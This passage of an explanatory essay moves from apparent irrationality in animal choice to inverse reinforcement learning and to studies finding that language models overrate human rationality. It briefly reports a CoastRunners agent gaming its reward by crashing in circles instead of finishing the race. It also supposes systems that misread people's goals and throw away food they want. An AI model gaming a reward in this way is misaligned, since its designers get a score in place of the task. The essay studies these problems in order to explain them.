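Experimenters can describe a choice to people, but an animal has to learn about the options by trying them, which may leave it better fed in one treatment than in another. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) tested whether this difference in feeding could produce a decoy effect. Their starlings chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. The birds also encountered one of two decoys, each poor value in a different way, and one decoy provided less food over a session than the other.

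In a group of six starlings, preference for the larger, later reward tended to be stronger with the decoy that gave less food, but the difference was just short of statistically significant. In another group of six, the effect disappeared when the researchers gave the birds extra food to make up for the difference between the decoys. They also produced the effect without a decoy by varying how much the birds ate. When they compared choices with and without the decoy in birds that had eaten the same amount, they found no violation of rationality. With so few birds, they could have missed a small effect of the decoy itself, but these last three results together make hunger the better explanation here.

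Schuck-Paim and colleagues think hunger might also explain the hummingbirds' behaviour. A bird that spends some of its visits on decoys gets less energy, so it may have more reason to choose the richest flower. They admit that this would require checking whether the birds made up for the lost energy by feeding more often. They raise the same doubt about another experiment with grey jays. Birds that had gathered about 25 raisins were more willing to go deep into a tube for a large reward than birds that had gathered about 62.

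But they don't claim that an animal's state explains every inconsistency. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes a full circle in nematode worms, which preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers had to adjust the doses to get this result, and they traced the irrational choices to interactions inside single sensory neurons. The circle may therefore be an accident of how a very small nervous system works, rather than a sensible response to the worm's prospects. Worms can be very consistent when they choose between foods instead of smells. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* found that they chose as if they were maximising utility.

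Starlings can also choose badly because an experiment removes the benefit of a useful habit, which is another case of mismatch. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between options that gave food with different probabilities after a delay. The birds preferred the option with the lower probability if it told them straight after the choice whether food was coming, although they couldn't use the information. In the wild, such information is often useful, because a predator that knows its prey will escape can abandon the chase and look for something else. The researchers calculated that the starlings' preference would maximise their gains if they could use the information.

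### Writing the circumstances into the options

A defender of rational choice can answer that the bird with two days to survive never had circular preferences. Schuck-Paim and her colleagues mention a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her irrational, because her appetite changed between the choices. Prospects and surroundings can also explain choices that look inconsistent. A guest who takes an apple when there are plenty of apples and mangoes, but a mango when only one apple is left, may be leaving the last apple out of politeness.

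The same treatment removes the bird's circle. "The thicket" is not a single option, because spending today in the thicket is much safer if the garden will be available tomorrow than if only the field will. If we describe each option more fully, we can put them all in order:

| Where the bird goes today | Other place available | Chance of surviving both days |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | Garden | 0.92 |
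| Garden | Thicket | 0.90 |
| Garden | Field | 0.81 |
| Field | Garden | 0.72 |
| Field | Thicket | 0.56 |
| Thicket | Field | 0.52 |

In every pair, the bird takes the option that is higher in the table, so its choices are consistent and maximise a single quantity.

This describes the bird well, but it prevents us from testing whether the bird's preferences are transitive. That test requires comparing the same three options in pairs. If an option's description includes the other available place, each option occurs in only one pair, so no choice can conflict with another. Even a bird that always made the wrong choice would count as consistent, because we could say that it preferred a day in the thicket near a field to a day in the field near a thicket. If we can describe options as finely as we like, almost any pattern of choices is consistent, and calling an animal rational doesn't help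 us predict what it will do.

In 1991 the philosopher John Broome argued that we should treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rule allows the diner's appetite and the guest's politeness to count, but not the colour of the fruit bowl. We then have to decide which differences are worth caring about before we can judge whether someone's preferences are consistent, so consistency is no longer a purely formal test.

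Biologists have a more definite standard, because they count only differences that affect fitness. The order in the table comes from the bird's chances of survival and doesn't have to be adjusted to fit its behaviour. A bird that chose wrongly every time would still count as consistent, but it would die more often, and the theory that it maximises its fitness would be false. The hunger explanation can be tested for the same reason. Schuck-Paim and her colleagues predicted that the decoy's effect would disappear when the starlings had eaten equal amounts, and it did.

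### Fit choices and consistent choices

The popular argument that Zilhão restated assumes that biologically rational creatures, at least sophisticated ones, are also economically rational. The bird is a problem for that assumption because it maximises its chance of survival, yet its choices among the field, the thicket and the garden run in a circle. A defender can restore the connection between the two kinds of rationality by describing the options more fully, but then selection implies only that the animal's choices are consistent under *some* description, which would be true of nearly any animal.

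A biologically rational animal can therefore make choices that look irrational to an observer. In the bird's case, any fixed ranking would reduce its chance of survival. Consistent choices also don't show that an animal is biologically rational. A bird that always ranked the thicket first, the garden second and the field last would meet an economist's standard of rationality. But if only the thicket and the field were available, it would choose the thicket and survive 52 times in 100, when choosing the field would raise that to 56.

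An observer can't tell whether an animal's circular choices are a mistake without knowing its other options, how hungry it is and what it can expect tomorrow. Someone who recorded only which of two places a bird visited could easily conclude that it had no settled preferences, even if every choice gave it the best chance of staying alive.

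## An AI system that assumes human choices are rational

A biologist watching a bird choose where to feed can at least assume that survival is good for the bird, but an AI system meant to help a person has to learn what is good for her from her choices. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods in which the system observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, which scores each outcome, and the system learns by trial and error to get a high score.

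Researchers want such methods partly because rewards written by hand can go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. A bug in the game gave it a high score for crashing round in circles, so it did that instead of finishing the course. A system that had learned human players' goal from them might have finished the race.

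### The usual formula

The earliest methods looked for rewards that would make the observed behaviour better than any alternative, which leaves no room for mistakes. Most later ones allow for them with the formula

P(*a*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*a*)),

where P(*a*) is the probability that the person takes action *a*, *U*(*a*) is the action's utility to her, and *β* is her degree of rationality. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably she takes the best option.

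Suppose that going to work by bus is worth 1 unit more to a woman than going by train. If *β* is 1, she will take the bus 73 per cent of the time, and if *β* is 3, 95 per cent of the time. The system runs this calculation in reverse. If it sees her take the bus on 95 days out of 100 and assumes *β* is 3, it estimates that she values the bus about 1 unit more than the train. If it assumes *β* is 1, it estimates a difference of about 3 units. Either way, it correctly infers that she prefers the bus.

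The formula makes bad mistakes rarer than slight ones, which seems realistic. But it implies that a person never makes a mistake more often than she makes the right choice. A smoker who wants to give up, but buys cigarettes on nine out of ten visits to the shop, will look happy to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Owain Evans and his colleagues with showing in 2015 that repeated mistakes of this kind mislead a system that uses the formula. Evans's project summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, gives the example that people often plan routes less well than Google Maps does. A system that assumed people plan routes well might infer that a driver who regularly takes a slow road enjoys it.

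### Why behaviour can't separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a cleverer system can't learn a person's goals and her biases together without assuming something about them. They describe a person as a pair, (*p*, *R*). *R* is her reward function, and *p* is her *planner*, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases. Her behaviour in every possible situation is then *p*(*R*). They assume that the system already has a perfect description of this behaviour and only has to identify the pair that produced it.

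Suppose that a woman chooses tea over coffee every morning. At least three pairs would explain this:

- She prefers tea and chooses what she prefers.
- She prefers coffee and always chooses the opposite of what she prefers.
- She doesn't care what she drinks and takes tea out of habit.

All three predict her behaviour equally well. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would always produce that behaviour from that reward function.

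Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific way to rule out absurd ones, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any such program can be used to work out the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behaviour alone. A few extra instructions turn that description of behaviour into a description of a pair. They can specify that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that she wants to do each thing she does for its own sake. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest.

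The second of these makes the person perfectly rational, because everything she does is what she wanted to do. If she dials a wrong number, she wanted to dial it. So a system can't avoid the problem just by looking for the explanation that makes people most rational.

A preference for simplicity also fails to rule out an explanation that reverses both a person's goals and his skill at planning. A man who usually stays healthy can sensibly be described as wanting to be healthy and planning fairly well. He can also be described, at about the same length, as wanting to be ill and planning so badly that he usually stays healthy. A system that accepted the second description would try to make him ill.

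Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible description is probably much longer than the simplest ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A complete description of a person would need many such details. The result about simplicity also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description, but they would already have to know which pair was sensible.

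A system therefore needs an assumption from outside its observations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. Dennett's intentional stance relies on one too, because anyone who adopts it works out what a creature wants by assuming that the creature is rational. If people were perfectly rational, a system that assumed this and saw them in enough different environments could work out their rewards, apart from the choice of scale. It would help if our evolutionary history gave us reason to think that people are close to perfectly rational.

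### The argument from evolution

An argument for the usual formula might run as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped the way people choose.
2. Selection favours creatures that choose well, so people choose well apart from occasional slips.
3. People who choose well apart from occasional slips behave roughly as the formula predicts, with a high *β*.
4. So an AI system can use the formula to infer people's goals from their choices.

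No published author seems to have defended this argument. Armstrong and Mindermann come close to discussing it when they consider whether many biases might be the best use of limited computation in "ancestral" environments. If so, a system could use this to infer what sort of planner to expect. They reply that this seems extremely difficult to do in practice, and that the idea assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

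Other writers have used evolution for different purposes. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology suggests that evolutionary biology might help us understand people's objectives. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that discredits them. These arguments cast doubt on whether AI systems should adopt human values at all, rather than on whether people pursue their values rationally.

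The argument for the formula goes wrong because it uses "choosing well" in two senses. Selection favours choices that raise fitness, but the system relies on choices serving the person's own goals. A couple who use contraception may be choosing perfectly by their own standards while having fewer children than they could. Conversely, a man who would be happier with a quiet life may compete for every promotion because status once helped men to reproduce. A system that assumed he was rational would conclude that he valued promotion more than quiet. If people's only goal were to raise their fitness, the system could learn what they want from biology without observing their choices.

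A defender could reply that people don't consciously pursue fitness, as the SPSP article also points out. Selection gave them desires, such as those for food, warmth and company, and made them good at satisfying them. This reply is reasonable for many everyday choices. But selection favoured satisfying a desire only as far as this helped reproduction, so it could also favour habits that regularly frustrate that desire.

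Selection may also have biased people towards the safer of two mistakes. Lowering *β* can't represent this bias, because it makes a person's choices more random but no more cautious. If a pedestrian looks both ways on a nearly empty road, a system can still correctly infer that she would much rather lose a second than be hit by a car. But suppose that, because a missed chance was worse for his ancestors than a refusal, a man approaches women who will probably refuse him. The system would infer that he hardly minds refusals, when he may mind them a great deal.

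Even choices that once served people's goals may no longer do so in modern surroundings, a problem called mismatch. And if a person chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, like the bird with two days to survive, the system could not fit a fixed set of utilities to her choices unless it took her other options into account.

### A man who throws away safe food

A false belief can mislead the system even if the person reasons perfectly from it. Suppose falling ill matters to a man 10 times as much as losing a meal. By the formula for unequal errors, he should refuse a food only if the risk of illness is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. His leftovers carry a 5 per cent risk, but he believes the risk is 20 per cent, so he throws them away.

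Given what he believes, he is right to refuse the food. But at the real risk, eating it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, while refusing it has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units, so he would be better off eating it.

Now suppose that an AI system knows the real risk and assumes that the man's beliefs are calibrated, so that he knows it too. Let *z* be how many times as much illness matters to him as a lost meal. The system will reason that he refuses the food because

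0.05 × *z* > 0.95 × 1,

which means that *z* is above 19. It has nearly doubled the importance he gives to illness, or more than doubled it, because it has mistaken a false belief for a strong preference.

If the man then puts the system in charge of his kitchen, it will throw away food that he would want to keep if he knew the facts. Of 1,000 meals with a 6 per cent risk, 60 would make him ill, so he would lose 600 units by eating them all. He would lose 940 good meals, or 940 units, by throwing them all away. The system throws them away because a 6 per cent risk is too high for anyone with a *z* above 19.

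Allowing for random mistakes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system uses the formula with a *β* of 2 and sees the man refuse the leftovers ten times in a row. If *z* were 10, he would refuse them about 29 per cent of the time, and the probability of ten refusals in a row would be about 4 in a million. If *z* were 30, he would refuse them 75 per cent of the time, and that probability would be nearly 6 per cent. The ten refusals are therefore about 14,000 times more probable if *z* is 30 than if it is 10, and each further refusal makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

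The system could do better by asking the man how risky he thinks the food is, or by putting the real figure on a label. If he trusts the label and starts eating his leftovers, he probably had a false belief about the risk. This test also depends on an outside assumption, that the label changes what he believes and not how much he minds being ill. But that is much easier to accept than the assumption that he was right about the risk all along.

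### What evolution can support

Evolution gives some support to a weaker assumption, that people are competent at familiar tasks their ancestors' lives depended on. When a woman steps round a hole in the path, a system can reasonably conclude that she saw it and didn't want to fall in. But the system should be ready to give up the assumption if she steps into the hole, since it is more likely that she didn't notice it than that she wanted to fall. Practice is often a better reason than ancestry to assume competence, because it also covers tasks such as driving and typing, which are too recent for natural selection to have prepared people for them.

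Evolution can also suggest which way people are likely to err. Since poison was more dangerous to our ancestors than a missed meal, a system that sees a man refuse food should consider that he may overestimate the risk of poisoning. This is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't establish that he believes the risk is 20 per cent rather than 10, or even that he is mistaken. A bias in the predicted direction can also have other explanations, as the research on men's estimates of women's interest shows.

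*Humans interpreting humans*, an online essay, uses natural selection differently, to explain why people largely agree about one another's states of mind. If a man turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, nearly everyone, probably including him, will think he is angry. According to the essay, natural selection is "lazy", so people use the same mental machinery to judge one another, and they judge others much as they judge themselves. The essay therefore proposes the normative assumption that one person's view of another's wants and rationality is informative about both.

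This is a better use of evolution than the argument for the formula. It doesn't require people to be rational, and a system could learn from ordinary human judgement that the smoker wants to give up. But agreement doesn't prove that people are right, since people whose minds work the same way can make the same mistakes. The essay also accepts that people's judgements of one another differ between cultures, and even within one person.

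### Other reasons for using the formula

Most researchers who use the formula don't need a theory of evolution to defend it, because it is simple and often fits behaviour better than perfect rationality does. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it does so for several sets of data. But accurate predictions don't show that *U* is what the person wants. A system that gave the smoker a high utility for cigarettes would predict his purchases very well. That is good enough for a shopkeeper deciding how many packets to order, but not for a system meant to help the smoker.

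A perfectly rational person may not behave as the formula predicts if she knows that the system is watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's rewards, but the robot doesn't initially know what they are. They prove that the human does better by teaching the robot than by acting as though she were alone. A cook might chop an onion slowly to show a robot how to do it. A robot that thought she was only trying to make dinner might conclude that she liked to chop slowly.

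Another approach is to include particular biases in the model. Evans and his colleagues developed methods that infer a person's preferences together with biases such as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply with delay at first and more gradually after that. Suppose a man divides the value of anything by 1 plus the number of hours until he gets it. An extra hour in bed is worth 4 to him, and the benefit of an early run, which comes two hours after his alarm, is worth 10. Eight hours before the alarm, the extra sleep is worth 4/9 = 0.44 and the run 10/11 = 0.91, so he sets the alarm. When it rings, the sleep is worth 4 and the run only 10/3 = 3.3, so he turns it off.

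The usual formula would have trouble with this man, because at night he seems to want to run the next morning, but when morning comes he seems to want to sleep. A model that includes hyperbolic discounting can explain both choices with a single set of values. It still needs the normative assumption that his real preferences are his values before discounting. Many people would agree with that assumption, since he may well regret having stayed in bed, but his behaviour alone doesn't establish it.

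*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) uses the idea that people make good use of limited mental resources. It calls the assumption of rational choice false and replaces the usual formula with a model in which people simplify a problem before they plan. For example, a walker crossing a park may ignore some details of the obstacles in her way and so miss a shortcut through a gap in a hedge. A system that accounted for this wouldn't conclude that she disliked the shortcut.

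A bias can even help a system infer a person's preferences, if the system models the bias correctly. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who can try for either of two rewards, but only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the system can't infer from her behaviour which reward she prefers. An optimist risks the fall to reach the larger reward, which reveals his preference. But if the system assumed he was rational, it would infer that he didn't much mind falling into the hole.

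Researchers can't list every human bias in advance, so Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a system learn how people plan from data. They report in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) that this could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong biases. But to make the planner learnable, they had to replace an exact planning method with an approximate one, and the harm from the approximation far outweighed the benefit of learning. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with what is already known about human biases.

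It seems most sensible for an AI system to model people's biases using experiments on human choice. These give more direct evidence of the biases than evolutionary history does, and the system can revise the model when someone doesn't fit it. Evolution may still suggest which biases to look for.

### Language models that overrate people

An AI system can also come to overestimate human rationality without anyone giving it the formula. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested several large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as whether to take a certain $5 or a 50 per cent chance of $10. They asked the models what a person would choose, then compared the answers with people's actual choices and with the gamble that paid more on average.

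When GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the better-paying gamble, where 1 is a perfect match. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the better-paying gamble and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Reasoning step by step did little to improve the accuracy of the best model, GPT-4-Turbo. Its correlation with people's choices rose from 0.60 to 0.64, while its correlation with the better-paying gamble rose from 0.41 to 0.93. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

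"Rational" here means only maximising average winnings. A woman who takes a certain $5 instead of a 60 per cent chance of $10 gives up $1 on average, but preferring to be sure of the money is not a mistake. So although people often didn't maximise their average winnings as the models predicted they would, the results don't show how many of those people were making mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, which is closer to inverse reinforcement learning. They used an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues in which participants saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others together is stronger evidence than choosing it when nothing else is on offer. The rational answers came from the usual formula without *β*, combined with Bayes' theorem. GPT-4o's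 ranking correlated at 0.95 with one set of rational answers and at 0.97 with people's ranking. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, its correlation with people's ranking was 0.87.

So people also interpret others' choices as though they were almost perfectly rational, even though their own choices between gambles are not. This is a problem for the proposal in *Humans interpreting humans*, because a system that learned from people's judgements of one another would probably learn the same mistake. Users may also find the mistake hard to notice, since a chatbot that overrates people's rationality will give the interpretations they expect. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices between gambles, so the study doesn't show whether people would have predicted them better than the models did.

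Researchers have found a similar tendency in games. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports on language models playing a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so a player should pick about 33. If the others have all worked this out, she should pick 22, and if everybody continues in this way, they all end up at 0. People seldom go that far. In an early experiment, nobody chose 0 and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10.

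Most of the models picked lower numbers than human players had, apparently because they treated their opponents as more sophisticated. If the real average is 36, two-thirds of it is 24, and a model that picks 5 will lose to a person who picks 20. These models were from 2024. The published version of the study included some from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that, in the published results, the models often lost by playing "too smart".

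The models weren't perfectly rational themselves. In the two-player game, a player who chooses 0 can never lose, because 0 is always at least as close to the target as the other number. The 2024 models still didn't consistently choose 0.

Most of the newer tests examine what language models choose for themselves. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all reason before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises its average winnings. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, though Ge and colleagues think this was so low because they had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximise average winnings. Comparisons between related models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was an important cause of the difference between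 these models and more conversational ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models responded more sharply to differences in average winnings when they reasoned before choosing.

In other choices, language models don't behave like coldly rational machines. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that they share money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often in versions of the prisoner's dilemma. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 models, including GPT-5.4, chose between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. The wording of each problem varied, for example by presenting the purchase as a treat or as a routine replacement. When the wording encouraged the models to think about enjoyment, all of them chose the expensive product more often, and on average they were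 more than twice as likely to choose it. People's choices shift in the same direction. But according to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues used, such wording should make a buyer care less about price and more about quality, and this happened in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and wording that they analysed.

A model's own choices are only indirect evidence of how it expects people to choose. An economist can maximise her winnings and still predict correctly that her students won't maximise theirs, and a model might do the same. There is some evidence that this is difficult for models. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares how people and models judge unfamiliar games, and reports difficulty getting GPT-5 to imitate a human novice. But nobody seems to have repeated Liu and colleagues' prediction task with models released in 2025 or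 2026, so it is uncertain whether the newest models still overestimate how often people choose the gamble that pays more on average.
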